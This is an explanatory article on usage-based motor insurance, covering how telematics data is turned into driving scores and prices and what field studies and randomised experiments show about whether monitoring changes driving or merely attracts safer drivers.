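# What telematics insurance shows about how behavioural scoring changes what people do

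## How does a driving record become an insurance price?

Telematics means recording how a person drives, including distance, time of day, speed, braking and phone handling. A device in the car, the car itself or a phone app collects this data and sends it to an insurer or its supplier. Usage-based insurance is motor insurance whose price depends partly on such data. The insurer usually turns the data into a driving score, a single number meant to predict the driver's claims, and uses the score to set the price. A driving score is one kind of behavioural score, which is a number that an organisation computes from records of what people do and uses to set a price or decide who gets access to something.

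Without telematics, an insurer has to set prices from customers' details and records. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, write the usual US premium as a base rate multiplied by factors for the driver, the vehicle, the location, past claims and credit, and the level of cover, plus a loading for overheads and profit. Most of these factors are proxies, meaning variables that stand in for something the insurer cannot measure. A postcode, for example, gives some indication of how dense the traffic is. Past claims are better evidence, but they are so rare that they may take years to reveal a bad driver. Henckaerts and Antonio, in *The added value of dynamically updating motor insurance prices*, studied a Belgian insurer with about 400,000 policyholders a year, and 95.6% of the records they used to build their models contained no claim.

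### The size of the market

Europe had 13.8 million telematics policies at the end of 2024, according to Berg Insight's *Insurance Telematics in Europe and North America*. Italy has 10.0 million of these, Germany 1.5 million and the UK 1.3 million. An announcement of the same study, *Europe and North America Insurance Telematics Report 2025-2029* (2026), gives 20.2 million for North America and forecasts 31.8 million by 2029. The IoT Insurance Observatory, an industry research group, puts the number of policyholders sharing data in the United States alone at more than 21 million in 2024, according to Carrier Management's *What if your car insurance reflected how you actually drive* (2026). PTOLEMUS (2025), a consultancy that advises insurers on these programmes, estimates over 60 million customers worldwide.

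ScienceBlog's *Car Insurance Apps That Monitor Driving Cut Speeding by 13%* gives a figure of nearly 40 million Americans, about twice the policy counts, without citing a source. The figure could be right, since one policy can cover several drivers, but the policy counts are safer to use.

Estimates of the share of drivers enrolled also vary. EMARKETER's *Telematics Insurance 2026* cites a survey in which 26% of US consumers had enrolled, and Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) gives a similar figure of one driver in four. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) used insurers' records and found that 13.2% of policies were enrolled in 2023, up from 9.5% in 2021. The Maryland figure covers one state and an earlier year, and it excludes programmes that charge purely by the mile. People who enrolled and later left may also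 inflate the survey figures.

### What the devices record

*Data Mining of Telematics Data* (Chan, Tseung and colleagues, 2024) describes the raw output of about 1,600 tracking devices in Romania. Each device logged the time and its position, speed and status every minute. It added a line whenever acceleration, braking or cornering reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration of a falling object, and kept a separate log of events at 1.5 g. Some lines arrived out of order, heavy rain or tall buildings made the position inaccurate, and some trips ended in long idling with no signal that the engine had stopped. Analysts clean the data and reduce it to a few figures per driver, such as kilometres a year, the share of them at night, and harsh brakings per 100 kilometres.

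Insurers collect much more than that. The 16 insurers with programmes in the Maryland survey listed items including seat belts, turn signals, phone screen activation and times when a car's autopilot forcibly disengaged.

Early programmes used a black box or a dongle that plugs into the car's diagnostic port, but most of the largest US insurers have since added phone apps or switched to them. A phone is cheap, but it goes with its owner rather than the car, so the app can mistake a passenger for a driver. Many Maryland insurers give customers a few days to correct such a trip. In September 2026 Carscoops' *Your Insurer's App May Soon Judge Your Driving From Your Phone* reported on a system from the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions and the telematics firm IMS. The phone calculates the score and sends it with some related attributes, instead of sending the raw record. That system and all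 16 Maryland insurers require drivers' consent, though companies have also built scores without drivers' knowledge.

### How programmes differ

Pay-as-you-drive insurance charges for distance, and sometimes for when and where the car goes. Pay-how-you-drive insurance charges for driving style. According to PTOLEMUS's *Usage-Based Insurance North America Study* (2025), seven in ten usage-based policies worldwide are pay-how-you-drive, and most of those are phone-based. Charging for distance is complicated because claims rise more slowly than distance does. Chan and colleagues found that claims rise roughly with the square root of distance, so a driver who doubles the distance should expect about 40% more claims.

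Programmes also differ in how long monitoring lasts. In a "rollover" programme, an initial period of monitoring fixes the price from then on, while a "leave-in" programme never stops monitoring (both trade terms are in the glossary of PTOLEMUS's *Usage-Based Insurance Global Study*, 2025). In a "try before you buy" programme, the insurer monitors first and the driver then decides whether to continue. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical US programme as three to six months of monitoring by app, with feedback along the way and a new price at the end. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study mailed out a plug-in device, wanted 100 to 150 days of driving within the first six-month policy, and applied the resulting adjustment to every later renewal. It told customers which habits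 counted (high mileage, night driving, speed, harsh braking) but not how it calculated a discount from them.

Some insurers only give discounts, while others add surcharges. According to PTOLEMUS, the US insurer Progressive introduced surcharges. In Maryland in 2023, the telematics adjustment at renewal lowered the price of 31% of enrolled policies, raised it for 24% and left it unchanged for 45%. The 45% figure is somewhat too high because some policies enrolled during 2023 had not yet reached a renewal.

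### From score to price

Nine of the 16 Maryland insurers use a score from 0 to 100, with 100 the best. Four use scoring that produces a discount factor, which they apply to the policy.

To turn a score into money, actuaries usually predict two things separately: how many claims a driver will make and how much the average claim will cost. Multiplied together, these give the pure premium, which covers expected claims and nothing else. The standard model for the number of claims is

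ln E(N) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + γs

where E(N) is the expected number of claims in a year, the x's are the traditional factors (age, vehicle, postcode and so on) and s is the driving score. The β's and γ are weights that the actuary estimates from past claims. Taking exponentials on both sides turns the sum into a product:

E(N) = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ) × exp(γs)

The part of the formula before the multiplication sign is the old prediction. The score adds one more multiplier, exp(γs), which fits into a conventional price list alongside the factors for age and postcode. An insurer can estimate all the weights together, or keep its existing price fixed and estimate only the score's multiplier.

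The numbers in this example are invented. Three drivers have the same age, car and postcode, and the traditional model predicts 0.10 claims a year for each. The average claim costs $4,000, so the pure premium is $400, and a 25% loading makes the price $500. The insurer measures s as points above the average score of 70, and γ is −0.02. To avoid losing customers, it limits each price change to 20% in either direction.

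| Score | Multiplier exp(γs) | Expected claims a year | Pure premium | Price with loading | Price after the 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.74 | 0.074 | $296 | $370 | $400 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.100 | $400 | $500 | $500 |
| 55 | 1.35 | 0.135 | $540 | $675 | $600 |

The weight γ describes a correlation in past data. If a driver raises their score from 70 to 85 by braking more gently, their price falls whether or not they become 26% less likely to make a claim.

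### What telematics adds to traditional pricing

Henckaerts and Antonio's study uses data from 2017 to 2019. Policyholders under 26 could get a one-time discount for accepting a telematics box, and the recordings did not affect what they paid later. The researchers first used the whole portfolio to calculate a price from 24 self-reported traits. They then kept that price as a fixed baseline and adjusted it using the young drivers' driving data.

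An automatic selection procedure, run 100 times on random halves of the data, selected four measures in at least 90 of the runs: yearly distance, harsh sideways movements, harsh braking and the share of driving at night. None of the recorded measures did much to predict the size of a claim, so the correction to the premium is based only on the number of claims. A policyholder who never drove would pay 2% of the ordinary premium. One with average mileage and no risky events would pay about half. An average amount of night driving would add roughly 10% to that, harsh braking 35% and sideways movement 20%. The uncapped corrections ranged from discounts of about 95% to surcharges of more than 300%.

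The Gini index measures how well a model ranks drivers by risk. It is near 0 if the ranking is no better than chance, and it rises as more of the actual claims come from drivers the model ranked as risky. On the 2019 data, which the researchers had kept out of the model-building, telematics raised the index from 0.136 to 0.207, a gain of about half. The percentage is large partly because the traditional model's score was low, having fallen by half from 0.275 on the data used to build it. Telematics also improved a standard measure of error in the predicted claim counts by 1.5% in 2019. It therefore sorts groups of drivers noticeably better, but most of the uncertainty about who will claim in a given year remains.

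These young drivers also had no financial reason to make their record look better, so this portfolio cannot show whether a score predicts as well once it sets the price.

The study also suggests why insurers limit price changes. Henckaerts and Antonio simulated how customers might react to the new prices. When customers were moderately sensitive to price and changes were capped at 10% or 20%, the insurer earned €7 to €11 more per policyholder than before, though it kept fewer policyholders. Without a cap, its profits fell below the old level.

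### Watching drivers and choosing them

Drivers who accept monitoring tend to make fewer claims than customers who decline it, whom the insurer prices without a driving score. This can happen for several quite different reasons.

The monitoring effect is the change in a person's behaviour caused by being recorded and rewarded or penalised for the result. For example, a commuter might keep to the speed limit for six months because the app is running. The selection effect is the difference between monitored and unmonitored drivers that exists because different kinds of people choose monitoring. For example, a driver who has always kept to the limit might sign up expecting a discount, while a neighbour who speeds does not, and neither changes how they drive.

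Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the cost or cannot see the behaviour. For example, a fully insured driver may tailgate knowing that the insurer will pay for the dent and never learn how it happened. Monitoring is partly a remedy for this. Gaming means changing what the score measures without changing the outcome that the score should predict. For example, someone who drives fast and then reports having been a passenger gets a better score but is no less likely to crash.

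Suppose that monitored drivers make 7 claims per 100 policies a year and unmonitored drivers make 10 (invented numbers again). The gap of 3 splits into two parts:

gap = (claims the joiners would make unwatched − claims they make watched) + (claims the decliners make unwatched − claims the joiners would make unwatched)

The first bracket is the monitoring effect and the second is the selection effect. Both contain the same unknown, the number of claims the joiners would have made without monitoring. If that number is 10, the whole gap comes from changed driving. If it is 7, the whole gap comes from selection. The insurer's books look identical in both cases, so they can't show whether monitoring reduced crashes or only identified people who were already safe drivers. Driving data can't supply the missing number because, as Ebert and colleagues point out, insurers record only the customers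 who opt in.

The Belgian portfolio shows that selection is hard to separate from the effect of monitoring even when the difference in claims is small. About 42% of the eligible young drivers took the box. Allowing for age, they made 5% fewer claims than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Henckaerts and Antonio conclude that there was no significant selection effect. They suggest, plausibly, that the box attracted no particular kind of driver because the recordings could not alter later premiums, and that parents may have talked some drivers into it. But their comparison measures selection and monitoring together, so it isolates selection only if the box left driving unchanged. To separate the two, a researcher needs to either observe the same drivers with and without the device, as Jin and Vasserman did, or randomly assign who gets the feedback and the reward.

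## Are monitored drivers safer because they are watched, or because safer drivers sign up?

The US insurer Allstate found that customers who choose its telematics programme, Drivewise, are 25% less likely to have a severe collision than those who don't, according to the trade publication CollisionWeek. This figure combines the effect of being monitored with the effect of safer drivers signing up, in unknown proportions. TRL's *Provision of telematics research* (2015), a review by a British transport research organisation, lists self-selection among the issues for any future study of telematics.

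Jin and Vasserman made the most direct attempt to separate the two effects, using claims records from a large US insurer. They attribute about 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers to monitoring, and the rest to safer drivers signing up. Their evidence that monitoring reduced claims is good, but the exact split is less certain.

### The insurer's data

The records cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, with nearly two years of data for the average driver. Jin and Vasserman kept only policies with one driver and one car, so the device and the claims tracked the same person. They focused on liability claims, which arise when the policyholder is at least partly at fault in a crash involving someone else. A driver can choose not to report a scrape against a garage wall, but has less choice when another person is involved. The average driver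 made 0.05 liability claims per six-month policy period, or about one every ten years.

The insurer offered monitoring only to new customers and only during their first policy period, so each driver who took part has a monitored period followed by unmonitored ones. The base price was the same for everyone. Drivers who joined got an average of 4.6% off immediately and a further adjustment at renewal, on average a discount of about 7%. They knew the device was recording them. It beeped when they did something that would hurt their score, and they could look up their trips online.

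### Comparing claims during and after monitoring

If drivers made more claims after returning the device, that alone would not show that monitoring had made them safer. Claims might have risen for everyone because of a bad winter. Jin and Vasserman therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much claims changed among monitored drivers and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same policy periods. Their equation is

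Cᵢₜ = α + τmᵢ + ω·postₜ + θ(mᵢ × postₜ) + x′ᵢₜβ + εᵢₜ

- Cᵢₜ is the number of claims that driver i makes in period t.
- α is the starting level, which is the claim rate of unmonitored drivers in their first period when the equation has no other adjustments.
- mᵢ is 1 if the driver completed monitoring and 0 otherwise. Its weight, τ, is the gap between the two groups in the first period, and it contains both the monitoring effect and the selection effect.
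- postₜ is 0 in the first period and 1 afterwards. Its weight, ω, is the change over time among unmonitored drivers.
- mᵢ × postₜ is 1 only for monitored drivers after they have returned the device. Its weight, θ, is the extra change in their claims when monitoring ends. If monitoring made them safer, θ is positive, because their claims go back up.
- x′ᵢₜβ adjusts for what the insurer already knows about the driver, such as age, car, state and past violations, and for the calendar date.
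- εᵢₜ is everything else, including luck.

The simplest version of the equation leaves out the adjustments, and its results are easy to check by hand. They give these claim rates for drivers who stayed with the insurer for at least 18 months:

| Claims per driver per six months | First period | Later periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored drivers | 0.045 | 0.044 | −0.001 |
| Drivers monitored in the first period | 0.032 | 0.039 | +0.007 |

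Claims among monitored drivers rose by 0.007 after monitoring ended, while claims in the other group fell by 0.001. If the monitored drivers would otherwise have followed the same downward trend, the end of monitoring added 0.008 claims per period. With all the adjustments, the estimate is 0.009, which means these drivers made 23% fewer claims while monitored than they would have made without the device.

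The average participant had the device running for only 142 of the roughly 182 days in the period. Jin and Vasserman scaled the estimate up to a fully monitored period:

23% × 182/142 ≈ 29.5%

This assumes that every day of monitoring reduces claims by the same amount. As a check, the researchers used differences in how long monitoring lasted, some of which came from faulty devices and postal delays, and got 29.6%. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary by the economics research organisation that issued the paper, reports 30% fewer claims during monitoring than afterwards. But the difference in the data was 23%, and 30% is the estimate for six full months of monitoring.

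Jin and Vasserman also repeated the calculation as if monitoring had ended six, twelve or eighteen months later than it did. They found no extra rise in claims among the monitored drivers at any of those dates, so the rise coincides with the end of monitoring and isn't part of a longer trend. Throughout these later periods, the drivers who had completed monitoring still made 0.004 to 0.005 fewer claims than the others, which is what selection would produce.

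The 30% estimate appears in both Jin and Vasserman's September 2019 draft and their later revision, which drops the word "Programs" from the subtitle. The changes in the revision's abstract concern the analysis of the insurance market.

### Splitting the gap

To see how much of the gap monitoring explains, Jin and Vasserman looked at the first period alone. Monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers with the same known characteristics. The monitoring effect was 0.009, so its share is

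0.009 / 0.014 ≈ 64%

The remaining 0.005, or 36%, is the selection effect. Jin and Vasserman used the joiners' claims after the device was removed to estimate how many claims those drivers would have made without monitoring.

Small errors in these numbers make a large difference to the percentage. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.001. If the monitoring effect were two standard errors smaller or larger, and the total gap stayed the same, the share would be 50% or 79%. The total gap is also uncertain. In the equation that produced the 0.009, the first-period gap was 0.012 rather than 0.014, which would put monitoring's share at 75%. "Between half and four-fifths" is a fairer description of the result than 64%. (Jin and Vasserman's model of the insurance market produces another 64%, the share of the programme's total economic gain that comes from safer driving. It is a separate calculation.)

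The split between the effect of monitoring and the effect of safer drivers signing up is also specific to this programme, in which 10% to 20% of customers completed monitoring and the record affected all their later prices. In Henckaerts and Antonio's Belgian portfolio, where a good record earned nothing, monitored drivers were hardly any safer than unmonitored ones.

### What the score predicts after monitoring ends

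Drivers' scores from six months of monitoring predicted their later claims well, which they would not have done if drivers had simply put on a good performance. In this programme a higher score means worse driving, and a driver who scored one standard deviation above the average made 29% more claims in the first period after monitoring.

Jin and Vasserman also divided the drivers who completed monitoring into five groups by score. In the following period, the best group made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst group made 40% more, about three and a half times the best group's rate. Signing up was a much weaker sign of safety than the score, and many risky drivers signed up. Some may have overestimated how safely they drove, and others may have wanted the initial discount, which did not depend on the score.

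Claims are so rare that knowing about a driver's recent ones did little to change what the score predicted. But the score also depends on mileage and night driving, so some low-scoring drivers may be no more careful than anyone else and simply drive less.

In a raw comparison, drivers who completed monitoring made 22% fewer claims in the following period than unmonitored drivers. The table above implies a smaller gap, about 11%, among drivers who stayed for at least 18 months. The size of the selection effect therefore depends a good deal on which drivers are in the sample.

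### Weak points in the comparison

Jin and Vasserman have no data on these drivers from before they joined, so they had to use the period after monitoring to represent unmonitored driving. This works only if monitoring has no lasting effect, because the method counts any lasting improvement as selection. Suppose that six months of beeping taught some drivers to leave more space, and that this lowered their later claims by 0.002 per period. Their claims without any monitoring would then have been 0.002 higher than the estimate. The true monitoring effect would be 0.011 of the 0.014 gap, and selection would explain only 0.003.

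Jin and Vasserman tested for learning using drivers' earlier speeding violations and could not reject the hypothesis that there was none, though this does not prove that nobody learned anything.

Timing could bias the result the other way. Someone who expects to work from home for a few months might sign up because their record will look good. When they start commuting again, their crash risk rises, so the earlier low risk looks like an effect of monitoring. The checks on later periods can't rule this out, because the problem would arise only around the time of joining. Claims per period also don't show whether people drove better or just drove less.

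The 30% estimate applies to drivers who chose monitoring. Jin and Vasserman point out that those who declined may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on the whole population would probably be smaller. They found no systematic differences in the effect between types of volunteer, but that is limited evidence about people who refused.

Jin and Vasserman count the 27% of drivers who started monitoring but did not finish as unmonitored. Of these, 97% left during a two-month grace period, when there was no penalty for leaving and the insurer was already telling drivers what renewal discount to expect. Their claims were only 4% below those of customers who never joined. So part of the apparent tendency of safer drivers to sign up comes from drivers with disappointing scores dropping out.

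Dropouts could also distort the monitoring effect. If drivers failed to finish because a crash had wrecked their car, the remaining group would look safer than it was. Jin and Vasserman found that only 13 of more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers fell within a week of someone dropping out. When they included everyone who had started and adjusted for how long each driver had used the device, the monitoring effect was larger. They caution that this estimate would also be biased if people left because they found they couldn't improve.

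### How driving changes during monitoring

*Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) used sensor data from one major US insurer to measure changes in driving that claims don't record. After six months, customers braked hard 21% less often each day than in their first week, but they did not drive fewer miles.

An earlier draft of the study, *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (2017), covers 135,540 people in 15 states who asked for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014. About 30% of them chose monitoring. The device beeped at each hard brake and stayed in the car for up to 26 weeks. After 75 days the insurer updated the discount, and drivers could then return the device and keep a permanent discount based on their record so far. The permanent discount averaged 12%, and nobody paid a surcharge.

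Soleymanian and colleagues compared drivers only with themselves by giving each one a separate baseline in their equation. The average score rose by 2.6 points in the second week, 4.3 by week 11 and 4.6 by week 26, from a starting level of about 62. When they left out the individual baselines and allowed only for age and sex, the rise by week 26 was 5.7 points, about a fifth of which came from changes in who was still being monitored. More than a third of participants left before the 26 weeks were up, and those who left just after seeing their updated discount had improved less than those who stayed.

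Most of the reduction in hard braking also came early, in the first six weeks. More than half of the rise in the score came within a week of starting. That is too fast to come from ordinary gains in driving experience, and it fits a response to the beeps and the discount. It also fits Jin and Vasserman's finding that monitoring itself changes driving. The steady mileage suggests that people changed how they drive rather than how much.

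The size of the change is harder to determine. In the draft, the average driver braked hard 0.61 fewer times a day by week 26. The draft gives a first-week rate of roughly four a day for each age group, so the drop is about 15%, rather than 21%. More importantly, the first week was already monitored, so a driver who became careful or cut back on driving the day the device arrived would show no improvement. Without unmonitored drivers for comparison, the data also can't show how much safer the volunteers were to begin with.

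Braking hard less often does not necessarily lead to fewer crashes. *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (Reimers and Shiller, 2018) cites a finding by the insurer Progressive that drivers who brake hard more than eight times in 500 miles are 73% more likely to have an accident. But hard braking may be partly a sign of tailgating or inattention, which gentler braking would not fix.

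The results by age are a reason for caution. In the 2017 draft, drivers aged 35 and under raised their average score from about 62 to 70, while those over 65 went only from 65.7 to 66.4. If better scores meant proportionally fewer crashes, monitoring should have reduced claims much more among younger drivers, but Jin and Vasserman found no such pattern. Claims may be too rare for the difference to show, or young drivers may be better at learning what the score rewards.

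### Being watched or being paid?

Monitored drivers who take more care might be responding to the discount or just to being watched. Researchers call the second response the Hawthorne effect. Jin and Vasserman could not separate the two, because every monitored driver knew about both the device and the money. The reward also came only at later renewals, and they warn that a direct payment for careful driving might have a different effect.

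Soleymanian and colleagues compared states to see whether money affected how much drivers improved. Some US states have "no-fault" insurance, under which each insurer pays for its own customer's injuries whoever caused the crash. Premiums averaged $131 a month in the four no-fault states in their data and $102 in the other eleven, so a 12% discount is worth about $16 a month in the no-fault states and $12 in the others. Scores improved by 5.7 points in the no-fault states and 4.6 points elsewhere.

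This suggests that money matters, but four states is a small sample, and they may differ from the others in traffic, weather or policing as well as in price. The researchers wrote in the draft that stronger incentives "lead to" greater improvement, but in the 2019 article they report only a correlation, and they report one for negative feedback too. Properly separating the effects of the discount and the feedback requires an experiment that gives some drivers one without the other.

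### Fatal crashes across whole states

Five large US insurers introduced monitoring programmes in different states in different years, starting with Progressive in 2008. If a programme only attracts safe drivers from competitors, the insurer will have fewer claims, but the total number of crashes in the state should not change. Reimers and Shiller used this fact to separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of safer drivers signing up.

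Reimers and Shiller used federal records of vehicles in fatal crashes from 1994 to 2014. They related each state's yearly total to the number of insurers with a programme there, allowing for permanent differences between states, national trends and the number of registered vehicles. Each additional programme went with 1.6% fewer vehicles in fatal crashes. The average state had 2.88 programmes by 2014, and surveys suggested that about 9% of drivers were enrolled. From this they worked out the effect on each enrolled driver:

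1.6% × 2.88 ≈ 4.6% fewer vehicles in fatal crashes

4.6% / 9% ≈ 51% lower risk per enrolled driver

The published article, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), still concludes that the programmes had a meaningful effect on fatal crashes.

The 51% is much too uncertain to compare directly with Jin and Vasserman's 30%. The 1.6% estimate has a standard error of 0.84 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from no effect to a reduction of about 3.3% per programme. For each enrolled driver, the interval runs from no reduction to a reduction of more than 100%.

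The result also depends heavily on the enrolment figure. Jin and Vasserman cite a PTOLEMUS estimate that monitoring made up less than 4% of the market in 2014, and with that figure the same calculation gives a reduction of more than 100%. Preventing one crash can also keep a second vehicle out of the statistics, but this is not enough to make that number believable. Many enrolled drivers were also no longer being monitored, since some early programmes lasted only 30 days. Either the programmes had wider effects or, more likely, the 1.6% is too high.

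The lower end of the interval is consistent with Jin and Vasserman's findings. If 9% of drivers were enrolled, all were being monitored, and each had 30% less risk, fatal crashes would fall by about 2.7%, or 0.9% per programme. The expected fall would be smaller if monitoring were temporary. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in yearly state totals.

Jin and Vasserman also question Reimers and Shiller's launch dates. They found that the dates for the programme they studied were up to four years earlier than the insurer's own data suggest, and they attribute the gap mainly to trials before the full launch. If so, some of the apparent effect comes from years when very few people were being monitored.

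A state might happen to improve its roads in the year a programme starts, so Reimers and Shiller separated where vehicles were registered from where they crashed, and allowed for changes in road safety in each state where crashes happened. Better lighting in Alabama, for example, would not protect an Alabama car in Texas. After a programme launched in a state, fatal crashes still involved fewer vehicles registered there, but the fall was statistically clear only for programmes that had started two years earlier.

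They also found that the reductions were largest in the first few years after a programme launched. They conclude that people made an effort while the device was recording but did not form lasting habits. This would support Jin and Vasserman's use of later claims to represent unmonitored driving. But the estimates for older programmes are so imprecise that the effect may not have faded at all. Temporary effort also doesn't fully explain a fade, because new customers kept joining and being monitored in later years. The total effect would shrink only if sign-ups were concentrated soon after each launch.

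## How much does driving change in randomised experiments, and does it last?

A randomised experiment can show how drivers who joined a programme would have driven without it, which insurers' records cannot. Researchers recruit willing drivers, and a computer randomly assigns each one to the programme or a control group. With enough drivers, the groups are alike on average in age, temperament, commute and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their driving then differs by more than chance would explain, the programme caused the difference, because safer drivers could not choose their group.

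In most of these experiments, an app or GPS unit records everyone, because the researchers need driving data from the control group too. Such experiments measure the effect of feedback and money on people who already know that a device is recording them. They leave out any effect of the recording itself, which Jin and Vasserman's comparison of claims included. Experiments also cover only people who agreed to take part, so they provide little evidence about drivers who refuse monitoring.

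### The Pennsylvania experiment

Ebert and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, designed an experiment to resemble an ordinary US telematics programme. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity whose funders include motoring clubs and their affiliated insurers, paid for it. The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram in early 2024 and offered $150 for completing the study. Participants installed a phone app that runs the same algorithms as many insurers' apps but gives no feedback of its own. After six weeks of recording, the researchers randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to four groups for the next 12 weeks:

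- The control group (372 drivers) got no feedback and no reward for safe driving.
- The standard feedback group (369) got a weekly text message with scores out of 100 for speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use, plus a weekly safety tip.
- The assigned goal group (356) got messages about one behaviour at a time, usually their worst, with a target a few points above their current score.
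- The chosen goal group (352) picked the behaviour and the target themselves.

Drivers in the three feedback groups could also earn up to $100 at the end, depending on their average score across all four behaviours. The table shows how each group drove during the 12 weeks, adjusted for earlier driving, age, income and so on. Speeding means driving at least 10 mph over the limit.

| Weeks 7 to 18 | Control | Standard feedback | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
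|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 76.2 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Compared with the control group, the feedback groups sped 11% to 13% less, braked hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often. These differences are all statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, with P-values below 0.01. (The P-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the feedback had no effect.) Phone use did not change. A peer-reviewed version, *A national randomized field experiment testing the impact of simulated usage-based insurance*, appeared in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. When Penn Medicine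 publicised it in January 2026, it cited "up to 25 percent" for hard braking and rapid acceleration together, but the 25% applies only to rapid acceleration in the assigned goal group.

The changes are modest in absolute terms. A 12% fall in speeding means about 17 fewer seconds of speeding per hour of driving, and hard braking falls by between 1.5 and 2 events per 100 miles.

Without a control group, the experiment would have understated the effect of feedback. Control drivers braked hard 8.8 times per 100 miles in the first six weeks and 9.7 times in the next 12, while the standard feedback group went from 8.5 to 7.8. The feedback group's own fall was about 8%, less than half the true effect, though the adjustment makes this comparison rough. The control drivers may have braked harder because of the season or because they had grown used to the app. Random assignment accounts for both, since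 the other groups would have changed in the same way without feedback.

Setting goals made no clear difference. The assigned goal group scored slightly higher than the standard feedback group, but the gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The groups may also have behaved more alike than the researchers intended. In the first week, drivers with standard feedback tried to improve 1.7 behaviours on average, compared with 1.6 for those with an assigned goal.

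The financial incentive to improve was smaller than it looked. Ebert and colleagues calculated that drivers in the feedback groups earned an average of only $2.67 more than they would have with the control drivers' scores, so almost all of the payment rewarded driving that people would have done anyway. An insurance discount based on the level of a score also rewards such driving. Either participants overestimated what improvement would earn, or the messages mattered more than the money. In the exit survey, 67% called the chance to earn money very or extremely helpful to their driving, and 54% said the same of the text messages, but every feedback group had both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

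Real customers might respond differently. About 90% of the participants had at least some college education, compared with 59% of telematics customers in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Insurers also reward customers through smaller monthly bills rather than a lump sum, score more behaviours, and often leave customers to open the app to see their results. The improvement did not differ significantly by age, but the Pennsylvania sample included only 38 people over 70. Soleymanian and colleagues, by contrast, found much larger gains among younger customers.

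### Why phone use did not change

At the start, participants spent 6.3% of their driving time handling their phones, or 3.8 minutes an hour, and about 4% speeding. Their average score was still higher for phone use (92.5) than for speed (71.2), because a score of 90 allowed up to about three minutes of handheld phone use an hour but only about 15 seconds of speeding.

Ebert and colleagues think drivers concluded that their phone use was fine. In the assigned goal group, the system first targeted each driver's lowest-scoring behaviour, which was phone use for only 4% of them. About a quarter of drivers across the feedback groups tried to improve their phone use. Ebert told Penn Medicine that the average driver was in effect getting an "A" when the danger warranted a "C". The researchers recommend that insurers put the scores for different behaviours on a common scale before showing them to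 customers.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because no group saw a stricter phone score. Phone use may instead be harder to give up, but an earlier experiment counts against this, because it reduced phone use when that was its only target.

### Feedback, money or both?

Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) studied Progressive customers in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*. The insurer emailed 17,663 people in its telematics programme, and 2,020 took part for seven weeks in 2019. Phone use did not affect their insurance price at the time, so the experiment's rewards were their only financial incentive to reduce it.

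The researchers tested weekly feedback that compared each driver with similar customers, a payment of up to $50 at the end, and combinations of the two. Two groups got weekly payments instead of a lump sum, which the researchers described as money the driver would lose by using the phone, because people tend to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. The table shows the change in handheld phone use relative to a control group, in seconds per hour of driving, with 95% confidence intervals. The typical driver began at 216 seconds per hour.

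| Group | During the seven weeks | After feedback and payments ended |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 (−51 to 6) | 14 (−23 to 51) |
| Up to $50 at the end | −18 (−46 to 10) | −1 (−36 to 34) |
| Up to $50 at the end, with feedback | −38 (−69 to −8) | −11 (−46 to 23) |
| Up to $7.15 a week, with feedback | −56 (−87 to −26) | −10 (−44 to 23) |
| Up to $14.29 a week, with feedback | −42 (−72 to −13) | −12 (−45 to 22) |

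Feedback combined with money reduced phone use by 15% to 21%, while neither had a clear effect alone. Doubling the weekly payment did not reduce phone use further. But the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the combination works better than feedback alone. Participants could have improved their results by relabelling trips as ones they took as passengers, but the three groups with significant reductions still had them when the researchers ignored those corrections.

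The quarter of drivers who used their phones most at the start showed no reduction in any group. Drivers in the next quarter down cut their use by 157 seconds per hour when they got feedback and the smaller weekly payment. Delgado and colleagues suggest that beating the average was too distant a goal for the heaviest users. These subgroup results are exploratory, but they are a reason not to assume that the riskiest drivers improve as much as everyone else.

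The Australian study *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* also found that feedback alone did not significantly improve driving. The 174 drivers who completed the trial received feedback alone, feedback plus money they could lose by driving riskily, or neither. Only the group with money at stake improved significantly on a combined measure of safe driving. The trial had too few drivers to detect a change in speeding, braking or acceleration separately.

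The form of the feedback may matter too. In a randomised part of the *NSW Young Drivers Telematics Trial* from SIRA, the insurance regulator in New South Wales, some young drivers got feedback from an app and a light in the car. Unlike a weekly text, the light responded immediately to their driving. These drivers sped, braked harshly and accelerated rapidly less often than other participants.

### After the payments stop

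Ebert and colleagues kept recording their participants for six weeks after the messages and rewards ended. The feedback groups' overall scores hardly moved:

| Weeks 19 to 24 | Control | Standard feedback | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 76.2 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
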